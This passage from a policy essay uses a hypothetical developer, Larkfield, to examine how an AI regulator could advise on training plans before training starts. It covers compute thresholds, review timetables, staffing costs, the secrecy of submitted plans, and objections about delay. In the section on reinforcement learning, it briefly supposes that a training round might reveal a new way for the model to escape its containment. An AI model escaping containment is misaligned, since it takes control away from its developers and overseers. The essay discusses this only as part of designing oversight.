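Their objections are weaker when the regulator only gives advice. A regulator doesn't need to know the probability of a disaster to tell Larkfield that 100 people per group is too few. But any compulsory scheme has to define what it covers, and doing so has become harder since 2024.

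### Which training runs would count

*Certified Safe* uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which Belfield describes as an emerging standard. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The operations counted include post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter on the post thought Anthropic's largest models might still have exceeded the threshold. Even so, a rule that applied only above 10²⁶ operations would not have covered most of a leading developer's releases that year.

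Belfield assumed that more computing power would continue to drive much of AI progress, and acknowledged that the case for these proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly, which they have. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The threshold would have to fall to a ninth of its old level to cover the same abilities, but Belfield expected it to rise over time.

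Anthropic's June framework used a lower threshold and added a size test. According to the technology site besthub.dev, it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer also had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. If Larkfield's run used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, it would be below a 10²⁶ threshold but above this one, so the framework would cover it if Larkfield also met the size test. The size test exempts small companies, but that would include any with unusually good methods.

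Regulating models by what they can do would be more direct, but developers often learn this only after training. *Certified Safe* would let the regulator extend the requirement to a smaller run if its design was unusual. A government could also select companies by their spending and require each to report any run that it expected to produce a model at least as capable as its current best. Larkfield has to make such a forecast anyway. If its forecast was too low, it would have to report the run as soon as a checkpoint showed the mistake.

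### A timetable for Larkfield

*Certified Safe* assumes that developers release a new generation of models every one to two years, and Belfield assumes that a company does only one or two frontier training runs a year. Releases now come faster. Anthropic's Opus models went from version 4.5 to 5.5 in about a year, with several versions in between. But not every new version needs new pretraining.

Suppose Larkfield pretrains one model a year and starts a major round of reinforcement learning every ten weeks. Suppose also that an AI regulator copies the European procedure for medicines, which allows four weeks to check a draft and then 70 days to discuss the plan and send a final letter. Larkfield would have to file its drafts as follows.

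| Stage | Planned start | Draft due | What Larkfield knows when it files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 March | 23 November | Results of small experiments |
| First round of reinforcement learning | 1 June | 23 February | Pretraining has not begun |
| Second round | 10 August | 4 May | Two months of pretraining checkpoints |
| Third round | 19 October | 13 July | Six weeks of the first round |

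The procedure is tolerable for pretraining, because Larkfield would spend the winter on small experiments anyway and could ask about its virus filter in the meantime. Some of the plan would become outdated, since at METR's current doubling rate the best models would be completing tasks nearly twice as long by the time the letter arrived. This matters more for the evaluation plan than for the filter.

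Filing late would be expensive. If Larkfield did not finish its draft until 1 February, the final letter would arrive on 10 May, ten weeks after the planned start. At an invented price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for those ten weeks would cost $336 million. In practice, Larkfield would use the chips for something else, so the larger loss might be its lead over rivals who are only a few months behind.

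The procedure is much too slow for reinforcement learning. Larkfield would have to describe its containment for the first round before pretraining began, and its plans for the second round before the first began. If the first round then revealed a new way for the model to escape, Larkfield's questions about the second would already be out of date.

A 30-day limit, like the one for the FDA's review before a first human trial, would help if it included checking the draft. Larkfield could then file on 2 May for the June round, with two months of checkpoints, and on 11 July for the August round, with nearly six weeks of results from the June round.

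One consultation could also cover several rounds. Larkfield might agree on a set of permitted tools, a containment test and a limit on what the model can access, then consult again only if it wanted to go beyond them. The FDA's predetermined change control plans work this way, and a similar plan might reduce Larkfield's six consultations a year to two or three.

If training needs permission, lawmakers must also decide what happens when the regulator is late. According to *Certified Safe*, a 1938 American law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. An understaffed regulator will let bad plans through if developers may start once the deadline has passed, and will hold up good plans if they must keep waiting.

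### Who would read the plans

The number of requests should be manageable. Belfield expects frontier regulation to concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. If eight companies each made six requests a year, the regulator would receive 48, less than a tenth of the number the European Medicines Agency handles.

Suppose each request took four specialists six weeks. The 48 requests would take 1,152 working weeks, or about 26 people working 44 weeks a year. Keeping advisers and assessors separate would double this to 52 people. If the regulator paid each $400,000, roughly the salary Karpf saw in Anthropic's job advertisements, the wage bill would be about $21 million a year. That is about $430,000 per request, or 0.04 per cent of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

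Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, though a government may find it hard to pay officials that much. The shortage of suitable people is more serious. A biologist who can judge Larkfield's virus filter probably can't judge its containment, and most people who can judge frontier containment have good jobs at the companies the regulator would be advising.

The scheme in *Certified Safe* would need more staff than this, because officials would also inspect data centres and monitor training. *Certified Safe* notes that better algorithms could bring many more companies over the threshold. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters had outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Lowering the threshold to catch more of the dangerous models would also bring in more companies. If 30 companies each made six requests, the regulator would need about 98 advisers instead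 of 26.

Belfield and Amodei would let private organisations do some of the work. This could add capacity quickly, especially if the government licensed them. But a private assessor's opinion would be of limited use to Larkfield unless the regulator had agreed to give it weight. The company should not choose and pay its own assessor, because an assessor who needs repeat business has a reason to give favourable opinions.

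### Keeping the plans secret

The application proposed in *Certified Safe* would include a full account of the model's design and training data, with the commercially sensitive parts marked. *Certified Safe* points out that the US aviation regulator protects aircraft designs from public-records requests, and that these designs are not regularly stolen even though they are very valuable.

AI developers have more to fear from a leak than aircraft makers do. Someone with a stolen aircraft design still needs a factory and hundreds of suppliers, but a rival who learns a better training method may already have the chips to use it. If the method halves the computing needed for a $1 billion run, it could save the rival up to $500 million. As methods account for more of AI progress, a trend that also weakens compute thresholds, they become more valuable secrets and developers have more reason to resist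 disclosing them.

Consultation before training has one advantage over testing before release: the weights don't exist yet, so nobody can steal them from the regulator. The plans vary in sensitivity. A developer reveals almost nothing by asking whether 100 people per group is enough. For the virus filter, officials could read a sample of borderline papers at Larkfield's offices. The small experiments behind its forecasts are much more sensitive, and a few named officials might have to examine them there without taking copies.

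Anthropic suggests that developers describe their security publicly in general terms and give the details to a designated agency on request. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the security level that would probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal staff. A regulator that stored security plans from eight companies would be a more attractive target than any one company, so it should keep as little of that information as it can.

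### Objections about cost and delay

David Sacks objected to Amodei's proposals as regulatory capture. In a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen, he also called the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

That would be a strong objection to a rule covering every model. A company that adapts an existing model to sort invoices should not have to wait 70 days for advice. A threshold based on computing power and spending would exempt it. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that people can download and alter. But requiring the invoice company to consult regulators would do little about this. It would be more useful for the original developer to consult them before training a model whose weights it plans to publish.

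Another objection is that delay could make the United States lose its lead over China. *Certified Safe* accepts that regulation must not slow American developers so much that they fall behind. Stanton reports that Amodei's answer is to combine regulation at home with export controls on chips, blocks on Chinese use of foreign data centres, and better protection of weights and methods. The United States can accept some delay if those measures work, but a long wait for permission is riskier if they don't. In either case, the objection doesn't apply to advice that Larkfield requests in November and receives before its planned start in March.

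Having several regulators could also cause delay. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. Larkfield might then have to consult officials in Washington, California and Brussels. It could send them the same plan on the same day, and if they asked for 300, 400 and 500 people per group, recruiting 500 would satisfy all three. But it would be harder to satisfy both a regulator that wanted certain biology papers removed and one that wanted them kept so the model could help with vaccines.

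Some critics think Amodei's proposals would cause too little delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver should stop, while Amodei is offering to slow down slightly. Anthropic's own 14-day wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

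*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how waiting periods would affect the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI), using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the forecast, a 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed ASI by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because the wait covers only the newest AI model, so most research continues with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. The figures depend heavily on the forecasting model, but this reasoning is sound.

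A compulsory wait slows development even if nobody reads Larkfield's plans, while good advice can improve the plans without slowing development. People who want a slowdown should therefore ask for one directly rather than rely on a slow advice service, because developers could avoid most of the delay by applying earlier.

### Voluntary and compulsory advice

A voluntary service reaches only the developers that ask, and careful developers are probably more likely to ask. Drug companies have a strong reason to, because they will need marketing authorisation later. An American AI developer needs no such permission, so a letter approving its evaluation plan is less useful to it. The government could make the letter more useful by promising to take the agreed plan into account when it reviews the finished model. A compulsory service would reach reluctant developers too, but if the advice were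 not binding, some would submit a vague plan and ignore the reply.

The voluntary version is easier to run. Larkfield can start training without waiting for an answer, so a delay only makes the advice less useful. The regulator can also begin with the questions it understands best and turn others away. A compulsory service has to take every request. If it can handle 48 plans a year and receives 60, 12 will be waiting after one year, which is three months' work. Developers would need the right to start training after a fixed period, or the queue would unintentionally block them.

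Secrecy makes the choice between a voluntary scheme and one with legal powers less clear. Under a voluntary scheme, Larkfield can leave out anything it wants to hide from officials. It might ask about its virus filter without mentioning that it plans to publish the weights, and the regulator would approve a filter that was much too weak. A regulator with legal powers could demand the missing information and punish false statements, but it would have to protect far more secrets.

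Developers will also want to know whether following the advice protects them in court. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not by itself shield a company from liability. By the same reasoning, Larkfield could not excuse a careless filter by showing the regulator's letter, although the letter might help show it had taken reasonable care. Promising immunity would bring in more requests for advice, but would give Larkfield less reason to fix a fault the regulator had missed.
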